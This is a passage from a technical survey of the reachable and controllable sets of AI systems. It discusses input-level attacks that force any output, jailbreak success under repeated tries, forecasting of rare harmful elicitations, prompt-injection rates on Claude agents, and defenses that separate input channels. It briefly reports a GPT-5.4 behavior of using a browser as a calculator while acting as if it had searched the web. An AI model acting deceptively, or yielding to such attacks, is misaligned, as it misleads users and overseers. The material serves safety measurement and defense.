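We call the right side F(x). Its length is at most |y| + M for every x, so F maps the ball of that radius around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function that maps a ball into itself has at least one point that it doesn't move. At that point x = F(x), so x is an input that produces y.

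As a one-dimensional example, we can replace LN(x) with x/√(1 + x²), which always lies between −1 and 1, and use f(z) = −3z. Then f(LN(x)) lies between −3 and 3, but adding the input back gives x − 3x/√(1 + x²), which is 2 when x is about 4.94 and 100 when x is about 103. Large outputs are possible because the block passes large inputs through almost unchanged.

The same reasoning shows what happens if the input has a maximum length r. The output can then be no longer than r + M. And if y is no longer than r − M, F maps the ball of radius r into itself, so the ball contains an input that produces y. This gives an inner and an outer estimate:

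Inputs x with |x| ≤ r can reach every output y with |y| ≤ r − M, and no output with |y| > r + M.

In the example, M is 3, so a budget of r = 5 guarantees that every output between −2 and 2 is reachable and rules out outputs below −8 or above 8. The true range is about −2.06 to 2.06. When r is smaller than M, the inner estimate, which is the guaranteed range, is empty. Every output comes within reach as r grows, but only if r has no upper limit.

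A stack of such blocks is also surjective, because each block can produce whatever input the next one needs. Jiang and Haghtalab extend the result to image generators that turn random noise into a picture through a fixed series of steps. Every picture has some pattern of noise that produces it.

They also tested the idea on GPT-2, with 20 sentences from newspaper articles written years after its training and 25 strings of random tokens. For all 45, gradient descent found input vectors that made the model output the text, at about ten seconds per token. The attacker could freely choose a new vector for every output token. In the experiments by Fort and by Kuratov and colleagues, a single vector produced dozens or hundreds of tokens, which is much harder.

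### A robot policy that can produce any sequence of actions

Jiang and Haghtalab apply the theorem to a kind of policy network that others have used for a walking humanoid robot. At each time step, the network receives all observations and actions so far and returns the next action. The first action depends only on the first observation, so some observation produces the desired first action. Once the first observation and action are fixed, the second action depends only on the second observation, so the same argument applies. Repeating the argument shows that almost any sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of observations.

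The argument works because the attacker supplies a new observation at every step. It fails for a language model that writes on its own, with only its last output vector as new input. There is then a limit to how far apart successive output vectors can be.

Jiang and Haghtalab consider the result more worrying for robots than for text. To make a model write a particular dangerous text, an attacker has to know the text already, so they learn nothing new from the attack. But an attacker may well know the path that would make a drone hit someone.

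They suggest that the observations could be a video played to the robot, but the theorem does not show this. The theorem treats each observation as a free vector of any length. A video can supply only the vectors that the robot's camera and image encoder produce, which may not include the required ones.

### Why attention alone is not surjective

Jiang and Haghtalab use two tokens to prove that standard softmax attention can leave some outputs out of reach when it has no normalization or residual connection. The first output depends only on the first token. The second is a weighted average of both tokens' values, and for some weight matrices, a token's weight on itself shrinks as its vector gets longer.

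In one dimension, let each token be a number and its value the same number. Let the attention weight of token j for token i be proportional to exp(−aⱼaᵢ). Suppose the first output has to be 0, so a₁ = 0. Then the second output is

b₂ = a₂ · exp(−a₂²) / (1 + exp(−a₂²)).

Raising a₂ increases the value in the average but reduces its weight much faster. The output peaks at about 0.28, when a₂ is about 0.86, and then falls toward zero. No choice of a₂ gives an output of 1, even with an unlimited budget.

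Networks with a single hidden layer can have gaps too. If the hidden layer uses ReLU and all its connections to one output have positive weights, that output can't fall below its constant term. Jiang and Haghtalab stress that such gaps don't make a network safe, because the missing outputs may all be harmless.

### Typed text and limits on input length

The surjectivity theorems concern free vectors, but someone who types k tokens can supply only Vᵏ of the infinitely many possible sequences of k vectors. The counting bound therefore still applies to typed text, even if the model can produce every output from free vectors.

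The theorems are also compatible with proofs that prompts have limited power, because those proofs usually limit the length of the input vectors. For example, the self-attention theorem from the previous section contains the exponential of the maximum length of the control tokens' vectors, so it rules out less as that length grows.

In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) study whether one prompt can make a model give chosen answers to many different inputs. They prove that the number of answers a prompt can fix grows at most in proportion to its length. If the vectors also have a maximum magnitude, then beyond a certain number of inputs, the share of possible answers within reach shrinks exponentially as inputs are added, however long the prompt is.

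Their proof uses the fact that small changes to limited inputs can have only limited effects. One bound they cite for a self-attention layer does not depend on the number of tokens. For inputs of length at most r, and with the norms of the weight matrices set to 1, a change to the input can grow by a factor of at most

(1 + 3r²) · exp(2r²).

This is about 30 for r = 1, 39,000 for r = 2 and 1.8 billion for r = 3. The bound soon stops ruling anything out as r grows, so it doesn't conflict with the surjectivity of a block that accepts inputs of any length. Meyer and colleagues also leave out layer normalization and require one prompt to work for many inputs, whereas Jiang and Haghtalab choose a new input for each output. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) had already found that, for a single layer and under some assumptions, adding more prompt vectors does not let one prompt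 fit every pair of examples.

Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defense, and they contrast such training with filters that check a model's outputs. Their conclusion may well be right, but the theorem adds little support for it when the input is typed text. The theorem holds for every continuous f, so it applies equally to a safety-trained model, an untrained one and a block in which f is always zero. Such a block can produce every output because it returns its input unchanged.

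We can therefore learn little about how exposed a model is from the fact that it can produce every output when the input change has no size limit. Two models can both do this, even if a three-letter edit is enough to make one give dangerous instructions and the other needs input vectors that no text or camera image could produce.

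## Estimating the reachable set by random sampling

Random sampling can estimate the reachable set of almost any system, because it only requires running the system many times. A researcher draws inputs at random, records the behavior each one produces, and uses statistics to put an upper limit on how much the sample may have missed. Cheng and colleagues developed this into a method for language models and image generators. Its guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works, but it covers only behaviors that random inputs produce fairly often.

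### How many samples one starting point needs

The method requires a finite list of N behaviors. "Even" and "odd" already form such a list. For continuous scales such as formality, Cheng and colleagues use the bins described earlier, and N is the number of bins. Their experiments use a tolerance of 0.1, which gives formality ten bins.

A behavior that only one input in a billion produces would still take billions of samples to find. The researchers therefore set a cutoff p (0.05 in the experiments), and the guarantee covers only bins that a random input hits with probability at least p.

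If a bin has a probability of at least p, one sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the number of samples must satisfy

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) ).

The formula includes N because m samples can't hit more than m bins. For a robot that can go left, stay or go right, N is 3. With p = 0.05 and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 80 samples.

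The resulting list is an inner estimate because every behavior on it occurred or, on a continuous scale, lies within the tolerance of one that did. With 95 percent confidence, the list also contains every behavior above the cutoff.

Adding bins raises the required number of samples only slowly if p stays the same. At p = 0.05, ten bins require 104 samples and a hundred bins require 149. But the probabilities add up to 1, so at most 20 bins can have a probability of 5 percent or more, and the guarantee leaves out at least 80 of the hundred. Covering 400 bins requires a p of at most 1/400, which takes 3,591 samples even if all the bins are equally likely.

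One example in the paper uses too few samples. It sets p to 0.001 for eight bins of a toxicity score and calculates that it needs 2,204 samples, apparently by mixing base-10 and natural logarithms. The formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the guaranteed confidence is about 12 percent instead of 95 percent.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the formula on Gemma3-4B, a small open model. They used 10,000 of its responses to approximate the true distribution of formality scores, then ran the method 200 times. The formula gave a sample size of 104, but about 40 samples were enough to reach 95 percent confidence.

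### From one start to most starts

The researchers estimate the controllable set by drawing k starting points at random, estimating the reachable set of each, and keeping only the behaviors that appear in all k estimates. Adding more starting points can therefore only shrink the estimate of the controllable set or leave it unchanged.

The aim is to find the behaviors that at least a share 1 − α of starts can reach. If a smaller share can reach a behavior, it should survive k random starts with probability less than (1 − α)ᵏ. The second theorem therefore requires

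k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α).

Here ε is the limit on the total weight of behaviors that the list wrongly includes, where a behavior's weight is the share of starts that reach it. δ_C is the allowed probability of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, k is 57.

The overall confidence is

(1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ,

where δ_R is the allowed probability that the estimate for one start is incomplete. If each of the 57 estimates has only 95 percent confidence, the overall confidence is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5 percent. The estimates for single starts therefore have to be much more reliable. At 99.9 percent confidence, each start in the three-behavior example needs 157 samples, or 8,949 in all, and the overall confidence is 89.7 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 11,000 samples, if one divides the allowed error between δ_C and δ_R in the cheapest way. The researchers' software finds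 this division automatically.

The proof does not account for behaviors just below the cutoff. A behavior with a probability of 4 percent appears at least once in 157 samples 99.8 percent of the time, so it can easily remain on the list after all 57 starts. The final list may therefore include behaviors that fall below the cutoff at many starts. This matters little for judging what is reachable, since every behavior on the list occurred at every sampled start.

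### What three small language models could reach

In the main experiment, a simulated user asked a model for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality. If the story missed the target, the user reported the score and asked again, for up to five turns. Another language model wrote the conversation openings. Cheng and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, with and without five example texts in the first request.

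Without examples, none of the three models could reach every level of formality from at least 90 percent of the openings, and all of them tended to write too formally. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached every level by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with examples gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without them, while for SmolLM3-3B the five turns of feedback gave wider coverage.

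The examples ranged from 0 to 100 percent formal. In the conversations the researchers read, Qwen3-4B mostly imitated the example closest to the requested percentage. When the user asked for 25.65 percent, it adapted the 25 percent example, "Wow I'm so tired", to complain about the weather. Part of the coverage may therefore come from having an example to imitate for each part of the scale.

The results also varied by task. The table shows coverage with examples and up to five turns, again counting a behavior only if at least 90 percent of openings could reach it.

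| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| Even or odd number | incomplete | 100% | incomplete |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

The low figures for word length are weaker evidence than they seem. With a tolerance of 0.1, the word-length scale has 80 bins, and at most 20 of them can be above the 5 percent cutoff, so the guarantee does not cover most of the word lengths missing from the list.

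When the researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without giving them examples, coverage of formality rose with model size up to the largest model. The paper's text gives five dialogue turns for this test, but the figure caption gives one, which would mean the models received no feedback. Larger models also had higher coverage in similar five-turn tests of text length and word length.

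### Reaching every value without matching the request

Larger models also matched the requested formality more closely, with the biggest gains between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. But even the 14-billion-parameter model missed by about 0.25 on average, while random scores would miss by about 0.33. With examples, the smaller Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09.

Feedback did not always help. When the user asked Qwen3-4B for 96.31 percent formality, its first reply scored 99.72 percent. The user told it four times that the text was too formal, but the next three replies scored between 99.62 and 99.64 percent, and the last reply repeated the second one word for word.

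The gap between coverage and calibration was widest for image generators. Cheng and colleagues asked for images with a random level of color saturation. Two generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A user could get any saturation by generating enough images, but not by asking for it. (The paper's main text calls saturation uncontrollable, although the results in its appendix show full coverage.)

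The object-count prompts asked for 0 to 20 of each of 80 kinds of object on a white background. FLUX-s did best, with a correlation above 0.9, but it was typically off by 3.5 objects.

A model can also be accurate on average without being fully controllable. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but its success depended on how the conversation opened.

### Behaviors that random inputs miss and attackers find

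Random sampling can miss behavior that is rare among random inputs but easy to produce on purpose, which is its main weakness for security. The robot from the first section, at position 0.7, goes left if its sensor reading is below −1. If the reading can be off by up to 1.71, only errors between −1.71 and −1.7 make it go left. A uniformly random error has a 0.29 percent chance of falling in that range, so 80 samples have a 79 percent chance of missing the behavior, while an attacker can produce it on the first try by making the reading as low as possible.

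The theorem still holds, because 0.29 percent is below the cutoff of 5 percent. But a target missing from the estimate may be reachable but rare, so the theorem does not support Cheng and colleagues' claim that such a target is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ.

No fixed number of samples is enough for every case. Lowering the cutoff to 0.29 percent would require 1,399 samples. But if the largest error is 1.7001 instead of 1.71, the probability falls to about 0.003 percent, and the number of samples rises to about 140,000.

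The problem is much worse with prompts. If a trillion of the roughly 10⁴⁸ ten-token strings in Falcon's vocabulary produce a certain output, random sampling has almost no chance of finding one, while a prompt search might find one in minutes. Guided search similarly outperformed random edits on the robot instructions.

The formality experiment has the same limitation. When given examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached formality levels that they had not reached without them, so the first estimate missed levels that other prompts could produce. The guarantees don't carry over to a different distribution of inputs. Cheng and colleagues mention adversarial inputs only as a possible future use.

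*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) measures the effect of such a change in a control system. Three methods used random runs to predict a set that should contain 95 percent of future runs. The researchers then changed the starting states, the controller or both, including a constant input chosen to push the system as far as possible from its central path. The sets from two methods then contained less than 95 percent of runs, while the set from the paper's own method still contained more. A sampled estimate can therefore remain valid under some changes of input, but the method must be designed to allow for them.

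*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly distinguishes which answers are obtainable from how likely they are, for language models that choose tokens at random. An input that can dictate the model's token choices can make it give an answer that random sampling would rarely produce. Training can then make good answers more likely without changing which answers are obtainable. Two models with the same worst-case reach may therefore give very different results under random sampling.

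### Rates in ordinary use

Typical behavior is the right thing to measure to predict how often a model will misbehave with ordinary users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for three GPT-5 models. The correlation between the predicted rates and the rates after release was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

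The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10 percent. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias.

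### Sampling from attacks

Drawing the inputs from known attacks makes sampling more relevant to security. *BEAVER* (2025) uses 300 randomly drawn prompts per task to estimate what share of a collection of adversarial prompts is risky for a model. In its privacy test, the share was at least 42 percent for each of five models, with 95 percent confidence. The guarantee applies only to the collection the prompts came from.

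Attackers can also try many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how success grows with the number of tries. Some harmful requests succeed often and others almost never, so the researchers describe the success probabilities of different requests by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n tries, then for large n and N,

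1 − S(N) ≈ (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)ᵃ.

The exponent a is small when many requests have a success probability close to zero. If 60 percent of requests succeed within 100 tries and a is 0.4, the formula predicts that 84 percent will succeed within 1,000. If all requests had the same chance per try, almost all would succeed by then.

With 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) Ranking attacks by their success on one try can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to the text was behind another attack at first but overtook it by the fifteenth try.

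The calculation assumes that each try is independent. An attacker who learns from failed tries could do better.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small sample of prompts to estimate how bad the worst of a much larger number will be. A model that chooses tokens at random may refuse a harmful request almost every time but still have a small chance of answering it. The researchers call this chance the elicitation probability, and it is informative even if the model refused in every test.

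They convert each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. On a straight line, −log q falls by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold, here by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It would then be about 6.1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of 0.2 and 1.7 percent. A test of 1,000 prompts can therefore indicate serious risk at 100,000 prompts even if none of those tested produced a harmful answer.

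Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and earlier versions of them from before safety training. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72 percent of the time.

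The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who adapt. Even an accurate forecast for a billion such prompts would not bound what a deliberate search could find. But Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find behavior too rare to matter in practice, and that it can miss behavior if it covers the wrong kind of input or gets stuck.

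### Combining search with sampling

Importance sampling uses a search to decide where to sample, then weights the samples to correct for that choice. If P is the original distribution of inputs and Q is the one used for sampling, each sampled input x that produces the behavior gets weight P(x)/Q(x).

For the robot with a largest error of 1.71, one could draw errors only between −1.71 and −1.51. One in 20 of these makes it go left, so 80 samples miss the behavior less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent when sampling the full range. One then weights each success by 0.2/3.42, the width of the new range divided by the width of the original. The expected average is 0.05 × 0.2/3.42, or 0.29 percent, which is the correct probability under the original distribution.

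Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling on small language models with a method that fits a distribution to the scores the model gives each token and extends it to rare outputs. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than plain sampling.

The same correction works for rare answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweights the answers to match the original model. This method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, while 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also guides the model toward harmful text, to prove a lower bound on its probability.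 Plain sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero for safety-trained models.

A researcher who doesn't know which prompts produce a behavior can approach it in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the tenth that produce the most severe behavior. They change these prompts at random, reject any change that takes the severity below the cutoff for that tenth, and again keep the most severe tenth. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

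They used this method to find prompts that make a model write extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The prompts were mostly about 40 tokens long and came from a random procedure based on a small model's vocabulary. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the answer length needed to be in the top tenth rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118 over successive rounds. About a third of the final group reached the 20,000-token limit, so the estimated probability that a random prompt reaches it is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03 percent. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would have found about one that reached the limit.

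The estimates depend heavily on where the random prompts come from. Nemotron-Nano-9B exceeded the limit for 54.5 percent of prompts drawn from its own vocabulary, but for 0.9 percent of prompts drawn from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat the numbers as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in real use. Their method agreed on average with plain sampling in the four cases they checked, but they didn't verify its accuracy for much rarer behavior.

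Prompts can also be hard to search in small steps, since changing one token may change the answer completely. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply the staged approach to a model's internal activations instead. They tested it on language models with one to four layers, using outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for actual prompts often found none that produced the output, and so estimated its probability as zero. The activation method gave estimates of zero less often.

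However, a positive estimate from activations doesn't show that any prompt produces the output, because the method samples from a distribution fitted to the model's activations, and some samples may not correspond to any text. Mishra and colleagues found the same problem with steering. For an inner estimate, a researcher would still need to find a prompt that works.

Parulekar and Liu also argue that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Their method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, an older method that tends to overestimate can be preferable.

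A staged search also requires some measure of progress toward the behavior. Answer length works well because an answer of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 800. The robot stays in place for every reading between −1 and 1, so its action alone would not be enough, and the researcher would have to use the reading itself. If a language model behaves dangerously only after one exact password, and a partly correct password doesn't change its answers, a staged search does no better than guessing.

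## What a reachable set says about steerability and misuse

A reachable behavior helps a legitimate user only if they can find an input that produces it. An automated search may run a model thousands of times for one target, while most people try a few prompts and stop. The sampling experiments showed that some image generators can produce every level of color saturation but don't adjust it when a prompt requests a particular level. Full coverage therefore doesn't make an agent steerable. It doesn't make an agent dangerous either, because the reachable behaviors may all be harmless.

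### Reproducing an image the model has already made

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate what a model can produce from what people manage to get out of it. Let r_X be the value a user places on the best possible output, r_S the value of the best output the model can produce, and r_h the value of the output the user ends up with. Then

r_X − r_h = (r_X − r_S) + (r_S − r_h).

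The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. If a user would rate an ideal picture 10, the best picture the model can make 9 and the picture they actually get 4, the gaps are 1 and 5. Enlarging the model's range could gain this user at most one point. (The paper's title uses "reachable" for outputs that users manage to get. In the control-theory sense, every producible output is reachable with the right prompt and random seed.)

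Measuring the steerability gap requires knowing what the user wants and whether the model can make it. Vafa and colleagues solve both problems by showing a person an image that a model generated and asking them to reproduce it by prompting the same model, so a perfect result is known to be possible. In the main study, 277 people worked on 554 images from ten image generators, with five attempts each, and other people rated the results.

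The raters said they would be unsatisfied with 60 percent of the attempts and very satisfied with 10 percent. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in 62 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. By an automatic similarity score, each person's best attempt was on average 23 percent better than their first, but much of this improvement took no skill. A language model that rewrote the first prompt without seeing either image achieved 52 percent of the improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87 percent with 20.

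Poor prompts explain only part of the failure. For 54 percent of first attempts, raters judged that the prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model generated. In these cases, the person had asked for roughly the right image, but the model didn't produce it.

A smaller study with five language models had similar results. Participants tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline to match a target version it had produced before. Raters were very satisfied with 17 percent of the results, and participants' last attempts were not reliably closer to the target than their first. Participants could not use words from the target unless they were also in the original headline, which made the task harder than much ordinary use.

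A different interface can make the same model easier to steer. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, participants wrote one prompt and then repeatedly chose between the current image and two variations of it. Reinforcement learning set how much the variations differed from the current image. Between the first and last image, the score for similarity to the goal image rose by 0.053 on average, compared with 0.025 for people who rewrote their prompts. For abstract tile patterns, which are hard to put into words, the score rose by 0.072 with variations and 0.029 with rewritten prompts. The model could already produce every goal image, so the improvement came from giving people inputs they could use.

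Shrinking a model's range can also make it easier to steer. A model that could make only one picture would have no steerability gap, but it would be almost useless. When Vafa and colleagues limited another generator to fewer random seeds, people reproduced its images more closely, but the generator could no longer come as close to images from other models.

### Miscalibration and side effects in rewritten text

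Someone who asks a model to make a text harder to read usually doesn't want it to become more formal too. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model makes the requested change and whether it changes anything else. They score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They compute these scores with fixed formulas instead of a second language model, whose errors could distort the results.

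Let z₀ be the original text's position in this space, z* the requested position and ẑ the position of the model's output. The steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ. Chang and colleagues split this error into a part along the requested direction and a part perpendicular to it. Miscalibration is the part along the requested direction divided by the length of the requested move (z₀ to z*). The side-effect score, which they call orthogonality, is the perpendicular part divided by the length of the move the model made (z₀ to ẑ).

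Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 with no other change. The model returns a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.6. The steering error is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. Miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because the model made only half the requested change in difficulty. The side-effect score is 0.3/0.36, or about 0.83, because most of the movement was in formality.

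The main test used 64 source texts from news articles, social media posts, novels and synopses, with 32 requests for each text. Every request changed three of the four properties by 0.1 to 0.7. Chang and colleagues spread the requests evenly over the space, so rare combinations such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the scoring used equally coarse steps so that vague requests would not count against the model.

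Llama3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Larger models were more accurate in the size of the changes they made. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Side effects hardly improved, and even the best model had a median side-effect score of 0.718. The tests covered models up to GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, so current models may do better.

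Some of the side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing, where difficult texts tend to be formal. Llama3.3-70B had a median error of 0.404 on requests that fit this pattern and 0.535 on requests that went against it, such as asking for a harder but less formal text.

Better outputs were within the models' reach. Chang and colleagues had the small Llama3.1-8B write four versions and kept the one with the lowest steering error. This lowered the median error to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one version. Each further doubling of the number of versions lowered the error by at most 0.031, so accurate outputs exist but are rare. An ordinary user would gain less, because the selection relied on exact scores that users don't have.

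Reinforcement learning made accurate outputs more common in a simpler test where the user wanted to change one of only two properties, difficulty and formality.

| Llama3.1-8B | Mean steering error | Mean miscalibration | Mean side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one version | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one version | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

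Nearly all of the gain came from better calibration. (The paper's text gives a side-effect score of 0.121 after training, but its results show that this figure is for the best of 128.) The untrained model's side-effect score is low partly because the model returned the source text unchanged in 13 percent of cases, which avoids side effects but ignores the request.

After training, the gap between the model's side-effect scores for unusual and common combinations shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because the score for common combinations worsened from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for unusual combinations improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

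### Why the size of the set misleads about misuse

Higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean more exposure to misuse. Suppose one agent can reach 90 of 100 listed behaviors, none of those 90 harmful, while another can reach only five, including sending private files to a stranger. Only the second agent is exposed to misuse, even though its coverage is 5 percent and the first agent's is 90 percent.

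A measure of exposure has to weight each behavior by its harm and by how easily an attacker can get it. One such measure is

E(c) = Σ h_b · p_b(c), summed over the listed behaviors b,

where h_b is the harm that behavior b does and p_b(c) is the chance that an attacker who wants b gets it at a cost of at most c. Cost can mean money, computing time or, as in the next table, the number of attempts. The table adds a third agent, whose harmful behavior is milder but easier to trigger, and assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently.

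| Agent | Coverage | Exposure at 10 attempts | Exposure at 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 behaviors, none harmful | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 behaviors, one with harm 100 and a 0.1% chance per attempt | 5% | 1.0 | 63 |
| 5 behaviors, one with harm 10 and a 5% chance per attempt | 5% | 4.0 | 10 |

The third agent is more exposed than the second at ten attempts and much less exposed at 1,000. A single attack rate reported without the number of attempts can therefore rank two agents in the wrong order.

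The sum doesn't forecast damage, because each p_b assumes an attacker trying to cause that particular behavior. It also depends on how finely the list divides behaviors. Splitting "sends private files" into ten entries for ten recipients could multiply the sum by ten. For a single attacker who picks the most damaging target, the largest value of h_b · p_b(c) is a better measure, and splitting entries doesn't inflate it.

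Measuring the reachable set cannot supply the harm values, so someone has to decide which behaviors are harmful and how harmful they are. The same movement by a robot unlocking a door is useful when the owner is outside and harmful when a burglar is. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, uses a list of 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An average over such a list counts mild and catastrophic requests equally unless someone adds weights, and it leaves out any harmful behavior missing from the list.

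An attacker's chance of success depends on their access. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 that plant instructions in material the model reads. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. An exposure score for Opus 4.6 would therefore mean very little without specifying the setting.

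Detection matters too. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 1 percent chance of getting the attacker blocked for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01),

or about 9 percent, even with unlimited attempts. Without detection, 1,000 attempts would succeed 63 percent of the time. The benefit shrinks if a blocked attacker can return under another name. An attacker may also spread the attempts over many victims by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. At 0.1 percent per inbox, that would compromise one agent on average without trying any of them twice.

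### Two views of the relationship

When the user and the attacker supply the same kind of input within the same budget, they have the same reachable set, so steerability and exposure are by definition the same property. A developer can then reduce exposure only by making the agent harder to steer. The policy responds to the input regardless of who wrote it, so a developer who makes a robot less sensitive to small changes in wording does so for both the user and the attacker.

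The view is also plausible when the inputs differ, because a useful agent has to let other people's material affect what it does. A user may ask an assistant to follow the steps in a colleague's email, and an assistant that never acts on the content of emails can't do this. For many requests, the harm also depends on who makes them. A website's owner and a thief might both ask the model to test the site's security, and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart.

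On the opposing view, a developer can separate the two by controlling how much each input channel can influence the agent. The robots on the track illustrate this. Suppose a user can push the robot directly by u at each step, while an attacker can alter only its position reading by d. Then

x′ = (1 − k)x − kd + u.

A steady push of one unit per step moves the cautious robot (k = 0.5) 2 units from its place and the reactive robot (k = 1.5) two thirds of a unit. But as shown earlier, sensor errors can move the reactive robot three times as far as the cautious one. The cautious robot is therefore easier for its user to move by pushing, and harder for an attacker to move through sensor errors.

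For agents that read text, the same idea means treating the user's words as instructions and everything else as information. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's FIDES design does this with information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and limits what it may affect. Because it works by fixed rules, its protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. But rules strict enough to block every outside instruction would also keep the assistant from following the colleague's email when the user wants it to.

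Separating channels doesn't help against an attacker who has stolen the user's password or a user who intends harm. The remaining option is to separate by behavior, so that the agent refuses harmful requests from everyone and carries out the rest.

### What defenses cost legitimate users

Sensor defenses fit the first view best, because true and false readings arrive through the same channel, and a robot arm that responds less to its readings can become worse at its task. But time-discounted training showed that a developer can sometimes reduce exposure with a smaller loss to the user, even on a shared channel.

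Replacing a robot's instruction with the nearest approved command stopped most disguised edits with little loss of performance on approved tasks. This defense applies equally to users and attackers, since anyone can get an approved behavior by sending its command but can't ask for any other behavior.

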